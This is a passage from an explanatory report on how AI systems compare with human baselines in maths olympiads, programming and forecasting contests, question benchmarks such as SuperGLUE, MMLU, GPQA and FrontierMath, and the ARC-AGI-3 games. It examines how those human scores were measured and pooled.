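Scientific American reports that in 2024 Myers and the mathematician Timothy Gowers marked the programs' answers by the same criteria as the students' and gave the programs a silver-medal score. But the programs worked under easier conditions than the students. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the computation took two to three days.

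The 2025 entries used the ordinary problem text and the students' time limit. In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its model also had no tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each of the model's proofs, according to Zira Daily (2025). Google took part in an arrangement with the IMO, and Willison quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its result.

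Some people close to the contest disputed that description. sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because having a few coordinators check some proofs is very different from using a process that all the officials endorse. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* complains that a company can keep quiet about a bad result, while the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the IMO's president also said that it could not validate the companies' methods, the computing power they used or whether people had helped. Official marking can therefore show that a proof is correct, but not the conditions under which the model produced it.

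The first claims of full marks at the maths Olympiad came in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the first perfect score to the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports the same score for Huawei. After the students had finished, companies received the problems and had to submit answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said the organisers marked its answers and the rules banned all human help, including choosing among several solutions. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says the organisers also marked Huawei's answers. But neither company disclosed how many attempts its system made or how much computing power it used, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ*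 (2026).

The evidence for the other four perfect scores is weaker. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul reports that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers. An AI marker may miss the same gap in a proof that an AI contestant does, so humans need to check these scores.

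Seven of the 666 students also scored 42, the maximum, so the best AI entries tied with the best humans in the contest. The contest can no longer distinguish the leading systems from each other or from its best students. The students were the strongest mathematicians young enough to enter, not the strongest overall.

Scores from different years aren't directly comparable, because the problems vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses ratings by a coach of the US team, who rates exceptionally hard problems 50. The models that scored 35 points in 2025 solved five problems rated 25 or below and failed the one rated 50. AlphaProof scored only 28 points in 2024 but solved a problem rated 40. Epoch AI considered reliability the real advance in 2025, since each model had only one submission and still produced five proofs without a logical gap.

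### Programming contests

Programming contests avoid arguments over marking because a computer marks the entries. A contestant's program passes if it produces correct output on hidden test cases within a time limit.

At the 2025 world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 university teams, each with three students and one computer, had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. OpenAI's entry solved all 12, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no university team solved. Both entries ran under the organisers' supervision but outside the official ranking. In OpenAI's entry, GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. Students may also resubmit, with a time penalty.

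OpenAI's entry therefore passed the best-human threshold for student teams, by one problem in one contest. The companies did not say how much computing power they used, but it was surely far more than that of one computer.

The website Codeforces holds frequent programming contests and rates entrants on their results across multiple contests, using a system similar to Elo. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median entrant in 2022. OpenAI gave its o3 model a rating of 2724 in early 2025, above 99.8% of rated users, and Google reported 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. The highest human rating has been about 4000. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 3455 would finish ahead of one rated 4000 about once in 24 contests.

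Developers usually calculate these ratings from a model's results on past contest problems, rather than entering the model in live contests. This works only if the problems are newer than the model's training data. The developer also chooses how many attempts the model gets.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, sets some optimisation problems for which nobody knows the best possible answer. Scores on these problems have no practical maximum, so the leader can keep extending the lead. In the heuristic division of AtCoder's 2025 World Tour Finals, 12 invited programmers and an OpenAI system worked on one such problem for ten hours. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, scoring almost 10% higher than OpenAI's system, which came second. In December 2025, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour AtCoder contest against about 800 people. This field was larger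 than the final's but was not restricted to the year's best performers.

### AgentDS

AI entries ranked lower in a data science competition. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day event in October 2025 in which 29 teams, totalling 80 people, tackled 17 prediction problems from six industries, such as detecting fraudulent insurance claims and predicting the shelf life of food. The organisers generated the data themselves and hid useful information in images, documents and text, so that standard methods applied to the main table would do poorly. Teams could use any AI tools.

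After the competition, the researchers ran AI systems on the same problems without human help and calculated where each would have placed. Three coding agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 would have come 9th, 10th and 11th. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had one attempt at writing a program for each problem, would also have come 11th. The much older GPT-4o would have come 14th.

The ranking depends on how the organisers combined the results. If n teams submit to a problem, the team in place r scores (n + 1 − r)/n, so with 20 teams first place scores 1 and fifth place 0.8. A team that skips a problem scores 0. The organisers averaged each team's scores within each industry and then across the six industries. A team that won every problem in one industry and skipped the other five industries would score 1/6 (0.167), more than the median team's 0.156. All the AI systems beat the median, but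 this is weak evidence that they beat a typical data scientist, since many teams evidently attempted only some of the problems.

The best team scored 0.860 and the best agent 0.510, but each agent had only ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. The agents did use a newer model than any the teams could have used in October 2025. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone, but the competition had no group that worked without AI, so it provides no score for people alone. Giving the agents more time would show how much of the gap comes from ability, and the researchers have published the datasets, so others can test this.

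### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters in a tournament give probabilities for future events, such as whether a company will launch a rocket by June. Organisers often grade these forecasts with the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

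"Superforecaster" originally meant a person with an exceptional record of predictions, but "superforecaster level" now usually refers to a higher standard. Recent work defines it as the combined forecast of a group of experts, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Combining forecasts partly cancels out individual errors. For example, if two people give 90% and 50% to an event that then happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while their pooled forecast of 70% scores 0.09. An AI system could therefore beat most individual superforecasters and still fall short of superforecaster level.

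ForecastBench compares language models with human forecasters on a growing set of questions about future events. In its first human study, in 2024, members of the public and superforecasters each answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. The superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.096 (lower is better), the public's combined forecasts scored 0.121, and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. Because the public's score was pooled, Lee and colleagues infer that models had probably already passed the average individual. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported a smaller gap on a revised scale, with the best model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081. It projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around the end of 2026.

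Several teams announced in 2024 that their models could forecast nearly as well as superforecasters, but critics found serious faults in the studies. Some used too few questions to support their conclusions. Others asked about events that had happened before the model's training ended, or let the model find web articles written after the event. Asking about future events avoids the last two problems because the answers don't exist yet.

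The website Metaculus, which also hosts questions on when AGI will arrive, runs forecasting tournaments that compare AI systems with people. In one series, its staff combine the best AI entries into one forecast and compare it with the forecasts of about ten experts on about 100 questions. Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup open to both people and AI systems. A system by the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Cup, and in 2026 an AI system won a Cup for the first time.

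That win put an AI system ahead of every individual entrant, which is a different achievement from beating a group's pooled forecast. Luck matters more for first place than for an average. A season has a limited number of questions, so when many competent forecasters enter, the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. The more AI systems enter, the more likely it is that one of them wins. Software can also revise every forecast each day, which few people have time to do, so the Cup is a poor test of judgment alone.

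### What a contest score predicts

An exam tests a small sample of what a person can do. Examiners can rely on it because abilities tend to occur together in people. Someone who can answer 200 questions on US law can almost certainly also follow a client's story and notice when a document is missing. The main objection to comparing AI systems with people on exams is that these abilities may not occur together in a model.

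GPT-4's bar exam result supports the objection. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile on multiple-choice questions and the 15th on essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work. The olympiad also shows that a problem's difficulty for people is an unreliable guide to its difficulty for a model. The first problem in 2025 was the easiest for people, who could solve it with a single geometric insight. Epoch AI found that no publicly available model solved it, and that the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that took a person one sentence.

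Even for people, contest results are an imperfect predictor of success in research. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus points out that many top mathematicians did well in such contests in their youth, but many others did not, and many high scorers never became outstanding researchers. He argues that contest skills are far from the most important ones in original research.

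Defenders of contests answer the charge of contamination by pointing out that the problem writers keep the problems secret until exam day. This is a strong answer, but it does not show that a model's ability extends beyond contests, because new olympiad problems resemble decades of published ones. Students also train on published problems, but a model can train on nearly all of them.

A good contest result is therefore evidence that a model can solve problems of that kind under those conditions. Its ability to do research or practise law must be tested separately. In July 2026, the same month that models achieved perfect olympiad scores, Asharq Al-Awsat described a study in which every model tested scored below 10% on 25 unpublished research problems. The study may not have included the models that took the olympiad, and such figures go out of date within months.

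## Question benchmarks and their human baselines

Many claims that language models outperform people come from question benchmarks, large fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmark developers either pay people to answer the questions or estimate how well people would do, and they usually publish the result as a single number beside the models' scores. Beating that number can mean different things, depending on how the developers arrived at it.

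### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

SuperGLUE is a set of ten English-language tasks from 2019. SQuAD, which has versions from 2016 and 2018, asks readers to mark the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. Both are now too easy to separate leading models, but their human baselines are unusually well documented. By 2023, the best systems beat the human score on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD. Declerck and colleagues traced where the human scores came from. Four of the SuperGLUE tasks show how much the methods varied:

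| Task | Test items people answered | How the researchers combined answers | Human score | Best of the top five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100 of 3,245 | Majority of five workers | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE: does one statement follow from another? | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five workers | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 300 of 1,400 | Average of four sets of answers | 80.0 | 77.7 |
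| MultiRC: questions that draw on several sentences | All 166 | Majority of four native speakers | 81.8 | 89.6 |

A sample of 100 questions gives an imprecise baseline. On BoolQ, the 95% margin of error around the human score is about 6 points, so people might have scored anywhere from 83 to 95 on the full test. The top five systems scored between 90.5 and 92.4, so these results don't show that any of them was better than people. The researchers also kept only workers who did at least as well as the median in a training round, so the baseline doesn't describe a typical crowdworker.

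Low pay and time pressure may have reduced other human scores. The 2,257 crowdworkers who answered ReCoRD, a reading test, earned $3.60 an hour, and the best system beat them by almost 5 points. Workers on the first version of SQuAD earned $9 an hour and had a guideline of two minutes for five questions, or 24 seconds each. The second version paid $10.50 an hour and suggested a minute per question.

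The first SQuAD baseline measured both correctness and whether workers chose the same boundaries for an answer. The researchers collected at least three people's answers to each question, treated one as the "human" answer and scored it against the others. If one person selected "in 1066" and the others selected "1066", the first answer failed the strictest test, which requires an exact match. A system can learn how workers usually choose these boundaries from thousands of examples. The best system was 8.3 points ahead of people on exact matches.

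Errors in the answer keys also lowered human scores. One MultiRC question asks what changes the motion of a moving object. The key accepts "Mass of the object" and rejects "The object's mass". Another asks for the age of an art collector who died at 81, according to the passage. The key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" but rejects "81".

Declerck and colleagues also asked 25 people at a language-technology conference to answer six WiC items. On three of the six, most disagreed with the published answer. The researchers had already picked out some of these items as doubtful, so the result doesn't mean half the answer key is wrong. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier study they cite of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When its researchers kept only the items on which five people agreed, people's scores rose relative to systems' by more than 3 points on average. On some tasks,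 systems scored lower on these clear items than on the full test, which suggests they had learned quirks of the dataset.

### What a majority vote does to a score

Most SuperGLUE baselines are pooled human scores, and pooling can raise a score a great deal. Suppose five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

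- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205;
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410;
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328.

The total is 0.942, so the group scores about 94%, although no member scores above 80%. A system that scores 90% is better than every person in the group but worse than the group's vote. If a question instead counts as solved when any member gets it right, the group scores 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.

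Voting helps only when people are right more than half the time. If each person is right 40% of the time on misleading yes-or-no questions, the majority is right 32% of the time.

People's errors are rarely independent, because a confusing question confuses many people at once. A majority score therefore can't be converted into a typical person's score without the individual answers. The RTE baseline of 93.6 could come from five people who are each right about 79% of the time and err independently, or from five people who each score 93.6 and make identical mistakes. A system that scored 85 would outperform the typical person in the first case but not in the second. Declerck and colleagues recommend that developers publish every individual answer so that others can calculate whichever score they need.

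### ImageNet and MMLU

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for a yearly image-recognition contest. A program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to, and it fails if none is right. The best-known human error rate, 5.1%, comes from Andrej Karpathy, then a PhD student at Stanford, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on 500. A second person labelled 258 images after practising on 100 and got 12% wrong.

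In February 2015, Microsoft researchers announced an error rate of 4.94% and described it as better than human performance. Karpathy's error rate was 0.16 points higher, but it was measured on 1,500 images and has a 95% margin of about 1.1 points, so the difference is far too small to show that the program was better than even this one person. The program was clearly better than the second person. Many of the categories are dog breeds, so practice matters a great deal. Later programs reduced the error rate to about 1%, clearly better than both people, but nobody measured how well a dog expert would do on the breeds.

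The expert baseline for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an estimate rather than a score any person achieved. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. Crowdworkers got 34.5% right. Random guessing gives 25%, so their score is equivalent to knowing about 13% of the answers and guessing the rest.

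For the expert baseline, the researchers looked up how well the top 5% of candidates do on the real exams behind the questions. On the US medical licensing exam, for example, a candidate at the 95th percentile gets about 87% right. Where no such figure existed, they made what they call "an educated guess". The expert baseline averaged 89.8% across subjects.

To score 89.8% on MMLU, a person would have to match the top candidates in medicine, law, physics, accounting and dozens of other subjects. The figure therefore describes an imaginary panel with a different specialist for each subject. A model that reaches it has outscored any plausible individual on the whole test, but could still trail the specialists in particular subjects.

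The date when models passed people on MMLU also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 scored 43.9%, already above the crowdworkers, when the test came out. Models took about four more years to reach the expert estimate. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts leading models at around 90% by late 2024. MMLU has since been of little use for comparing the strongest models.

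### GPQA and its several expert scores

GPQA, a science test from 2023, did use specialists for its human baseline. It has 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts in each field wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Specialists who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered them. So did skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

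Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the subset includes only questions that both specialist reviewers got right and most non-specialists got wrong. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that compiled human baselines for about 20 benchmarks, lists two different specialist scores for GPQA Diamond.

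| People | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the original study | All 448 | 65% |
| The same, discounting mistakes recognised afterwards | All 448 | 74% |
| Skilled non-specialists | All 448 | 34% |
| Specialists in the original study | Diamond | 81.2% |
| Skilled non-specialists | Diamond | 21.9% |
| Specialists recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% |

The original study's Diamond scores exaggerate the gap between specialists and others. The developers used people's answers to choose the questions, then scored those same people on them. A question that a non-specialist got right by luck was less likely to stay in the set, so the non-specialists scored below the 25% that random guessing would give. The selection also raised the specialists' score. OpenAI's specialists took no part in choosing the questions, so their 69.7% is probably a better estimate of how a new specialist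 would do.

Whether OpenAI's o1 outperformed human experts in September 2024 depends on which of these scores is the baseline. It scored 78%, and a press report reproduced in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* called it the first language model to beat PhD-level scholars on Diamond. That claim holds against the 69.7% baseline but not the 81.2% one. With 198 questions, the margin of error on o1's score is about 6 points, so its lead over the lower baseline was fairly clear, but its difference from the higher one was not statistically significant.

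Models have since passed both figures. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to OpenAI. Scores still depend on test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* documentation lists runs from December 2025 in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes to answer the Diamond questions and scored 92.9%, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2's immediate predecessor, took two minutes and scored 65.2%, below both specialist baselines. In so short a run, the model probably had little or no time to reason before it answered.

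Each specialist answered questions only in their own field, so a model that scores above 90% has outperformed typical specialists in their areas of expertise. This is a stronger result than beating generalists, but it doesn't reach the best-human threshold. Nobody has published how the strongest physicists would score if they had a day for each physics question.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has no measured human score. Specialists around the world contributed its 2,500 questions, which cover a broad range of subjects. The organisers first gave each proposed question to leading models and dropped it if the models answered correctly. This filtering partly explains the low scores at launch.

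The best model scored 8.8% in 2025, and about a year later Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored over 50%, according to Virtual Uncle's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, a blog summary of a Stanford University survey. This shows rapid progress among models, but it is impossible to say when, or whether, they passed people. At least three human scores would be useful:

- the score of one well-educated person on the whole exam, which would probably be very low;
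- the score of specialists who each answer questions in their own field;
- the pooled score of a large panel that covers every subject.

A model that scores 50% almost certainly beats any one person on the whole exam, because nobody knows half the answers across so many specialities. It is not known whether the model beats specialists in their own fields. The question writers cannot provide that specialist baseline, because each already has the answer to any question they wrote.

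Without human results, it is also hard to tell the highest score a model could reach by answering correctly. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If so, a model could score 100% only by reproducing those errors. If specialists had taken the exam first, their disagreements with the answer key would have exposed many of them.

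### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems with hidden answers, commissioned by Epoch AI. The main set originally had 300 problems in three tiers, and a fourth tier added 50 exceptionally difficult ones. Specialists might need hours or days to solve many of the problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). A model gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing for partial progress. It doesn't have to prove its answer, so a correct guess based on a pattern earns full credit.

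Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 to find a human baseline. About 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five, with internet access and four and a half hours for 23 problems. The average team solved about 19% of them. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini solved 22% (five problems), which beat the average team but not the pooled human score of 35% (eight problems). The pooled score counts every problem that at least one team solved.

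The pooled score also shows that the teams' errors were far from independent. If eight teams each had a 19% chance of solving any given problem, independently of the others, at least one team would solve 1 − 0.81⁸, or 81% of the problems. The actual figure was 35%, so the teams mostly solved the same few problems.

Comparing the pooled score with one run of a model favors people, because the teams had eight attempts between them. Models also do better with more attempts. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of the main set in a single run, 43% at least once over eight runs, and 46% at least once over 32. A fair comparison would set one team against one run, or eight teams against eight runs, on the same problems. The pooled human score is still the more demanding standard in one respect, because it combines the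 work of people with different training, while repeated runs of one model tend to share the same weaknesses.

The time limit, however, put the teams at a disadvantage. They had less than 12 minutes per problem if they worked together, or about an hour of one person's time per problem if a team of five divided them up. Such problems can take a specialist days, so the competition measured only what good mathematicians can do quickly.

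Models improved much faster on the fourth tier than early results suggested. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of Epoch AI's 48 test problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark after an audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction left 43 problems in Tier 4, that all scores rose and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the tier with 88%. The human competition took place before the audit, so some correct human answers may have counted as wrong.

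A score of 88% means solving about 38 of the 43 problems. A stronger model could improve on only about five, so the tier was already close to saturation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 test problems and their solutions, so its own models' scores could be contaminated. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 and can check OpenAI's models on those alone. OpenAI's access doesn't explain Fable 5's result, because that model comes from a different company.

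Tier 4 has no human baseline because the competition covered only the easier tiers. One mathematician would be very unlikely to solve 38 such problems from different fields in any reasonable time, so Fable 5 has very probably passed the best-human threshold for the tier as a whole. Nobody has compared it with the leading specialist on each problem.

### Charts with a human line

Charts for general readers often put many benchmarks on one graph with human performance as a horizontal line. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) covers 12 benchmarks from 1998 to 2023, including ImageNet, MMLU, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. On each, human performance is 0 and the first AI score is −100. A score therefore appears on the chart as

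100 × (score − human score)/(human score − first AI score).

Suppose people score 90% on two tests and the latest AI system scores 95% on both. The first AI system scored 40% on test A and 85% on test B. The latest system then appears at 100 × 5/50, or 10, on test A and at 100 × 5/5, or 100, on test B. The same 5-point lead over people looks ten times larger on test B because the first system's score was already close to the human score there.

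The line also combines very different comparison groups. The group is mainly one graduate student for ImageNet, a vote among crowdworkers for most of SuperGLUE, and a hypothetical panel for MMLU. If the MMLU line used crowdworkers instead, GPT-3 would have started above it. The chart shows no margin of error for any of these baselines, so a system can appear to cross the line when the difference is smaller than the measurement error.

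Labels can exaggerate the results further. Our World in Data lists SQuAD under "Reading comprehension". It lists HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short description, under "Predictive reasoning". The first label could lead a reader to conclude that machines surpassed people at reading, when they surpassed people at marking answers in Wikipedia paragraphs.

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, has used a similar chart that shows each score as a percentage of the human baseline, with the line at 100%. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) claims that several leading models "meet or exceed human baselines" on PhD-level science questions, multimodal reasoning (which combines text with images) and competition mathematics. The science claim holds whichever specialist score for GPQA is used as the baseline. But o1's score of 78% would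 have appeared above the line, at 112%, with OpenAI's baseline and below it, at 96%, with the original study's. Virtual Uncle's account of the Index gives the baseline as 81.2%, which is the original study's figure.

Scores expressed as a percentage of the human baseline also have a different maximum on each test. A perfect score is 143% of a 69.7% baseline but only 111% of MMLU's 89.8%. Curves that flatten just above the human line may therefore reflect the test's maximum score rather than the limit of the systems' abilities. Random guessing on GPQA would appear as 36% of specialist performance, though it requires no knowledge of science.

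### Putting people and models on one scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to replace the separate human baselines with a single scale. It started with a statistical method developed by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which uses all the available scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. The lab then added groups of people as though they were models. Their estimated capability was 0.55 for average humans, 1.54 for skilled generalists, 2.54 for domain experts and 4.53 for top performers. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data at the time, scored 2.81, between a typical domain expert and a committee of experts (2.97).

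These positions depend on very little human data, usually two to four scores per group, and some of those scores are a single person's result. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the "top performer" is a three-time olympiad gold medallist who scored 90%, and the "skilled generalist" is a computer science PhD student who scored 40%.

The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks the lab included. When it used all 38, average humans ranked above domain experts. Researchers had mostly given average people common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were long hard for AI, and had given experts difficult science questions. The method rates anyone who does well on tests that are hard for AI as very capable. The lab removed eight benchmarks to restore the expected order. This is reasonable for comparing technical skills, but it excludes some of the tasks where people compared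 best with models.

Romero and colleagues propose a scale that doesn't depend on what AI finds hard. They define the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p),

where p is that share and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer has L = 0, one that a tenth of people can answer has L = 1, and one that a hundredth can answer has L = 2. If 2% of people would succeed, p = 0.02 and L = −log₁₀(0.02), or about 1.7. A question that half of all people can answer has L = 0.3, so this is roughly the median-human threshold. A question that only one person alive could answer would have L of about 9.9. (In one of their calculations, Romero and colleagues use a version of the formula that is half a level higher, which would make the 1.7 a 2.2.)

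The main advantage is that the comparison group stays the same across tests. "Level 2 in mathematics and level 4 in factual knowledge" would mean matching the top 1% of people in mathematics and the top 0.01% in factual knowledge. The scale would also replace a single pass or fail with a profile across 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. However, the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so a system can reach the median on this scale more easily than the median of healthy adults.

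The base matters when different abilities share a scale. Romero and colleagues had a language model assign questions to existing written descriptions of levels 0 to 5 for each ability. They then estimated the base for each ability, which is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. It was about 5 for knowledge, about 32 for "volume" (which reflects how long a task takes), and only 1.6 for comprehension. Before this correction, a model at level 4 in comprehension and volume would have looked equally strong in both, although far fewer people can reach level 4 in volume.

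The weak point is how Romero and colleagues estimate p. No one has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, and the available results come mainly from school students, online volunteers and British adults. The researchers therefore give a language model a question, the success rate in the sample and a description of who took part, and ask it what share of the world's population would succeed. In one example, 19% of 15-year-olds in an international study worked out a man's walking speed from a formula. The model's estimate has to account for people unlike those students, such as adults who have forgotten their algebra and people who never went to school.

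They tested this step where the true answer was known, by giving language models one subgroup's success rate and asking for the rate in the full sample. This worked well on ICAR, a set of short reasoning puzzles, where the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when using the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the models' adjustments made the ranking of questions worse. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true success rates, depending on the model, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. The correlation between estimated and true rates was about 0.59 for a group dominated by Western and English-speaking countries, and close to zero for a group that included Singapore, South Korea and Egypt.

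Romero and colleagues interpret the failure as a sign of cultural distance from the models' training data and expect better models and data to reduce it. They may be right, but a scale for the whole world has to work for Egypt and South Korea as well as for England. The logarithm makes moderate errors less serious, since an estimate of p that is double the true value changes L by only 0.3 when B = 10. Errors could be much larger for the hardest questions. School tests and short puzzles contain few questions that only one person in 100,000 can answer, so there is little human data to check estimates for questions like those in GPQA or FrontierMath, which are now used to compare the strongest models.

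## New puzzles given to people and models: the ARC-AGI tests

Researchers can get around the shortage of human data by writing new puzzles and giving them to people and models under similar conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with its ARC-AGI tests. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, has an unusually well-documented human baseline, but "human performance" on it can still mean several things.

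### The three versions

The AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, so the puzzles require no specialist knowledge and each has its own rule. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on these puzzles in 2024.

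ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. According to the launch paper for the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second. Models caught up with people on the second test too. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of the puzzles, and that on some puzzles only two to five of nine people had found the intended solution. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 95%.

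Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. ARC-AGI stores each colour as a number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt didn't mention colours or ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. The correct matches show that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the private test items.

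ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The board is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each has several levels, starting with an easy one that works as a tutorial. ARC Prize has published 25 games and keeps the other 110 private. The private games are harder and work differently from the public ones, so that practice on the public set helps less.

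### The human study

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. (The launch paper reports 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.) The organisers did not select people for skill at puzzles. Participants came for 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, which was new to them. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30.

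People and models received the same information, a much closer match than in SuperGLUE. Both got a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", along with a list of available actions. Neither group learned that the games came from ARC Prize.

Test conditions still differ between people and models. People saw a picture of the board, while models received it as text. People had limited time, whereas ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level. The $5 bonus for solving a game didn't depend on how many actions people took, so they had little reason to use fewer. ARC Prize also excluded participants who rushed through games without much effort. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but it makes the human results somewhat better than they would be if all participants were included.

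### Solvable by people, but not by everyone

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, playing separately, finished every level of each game. The developers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people finished. The 100% therefore results from how the games were chosen, and it is a kind of pooled human score rather than any one person's result. The choice of games also worked against the models, because ARC Prize designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

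Individual people failed often. ARC Prize's data for the public games include these solve rates:

| Public game | People who tried it | People who solved it | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| s5i5 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

People succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the people who tried succeeded.

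The third human figure is an average score, which gives partial credit for finishing some levels and deducts credit for using many actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the logs are public, so others can check the estimate. The average tester would probably score lower on the private games because they are harder.

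### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores a model on each level it completes by comparing its number of actions with a human baseline:

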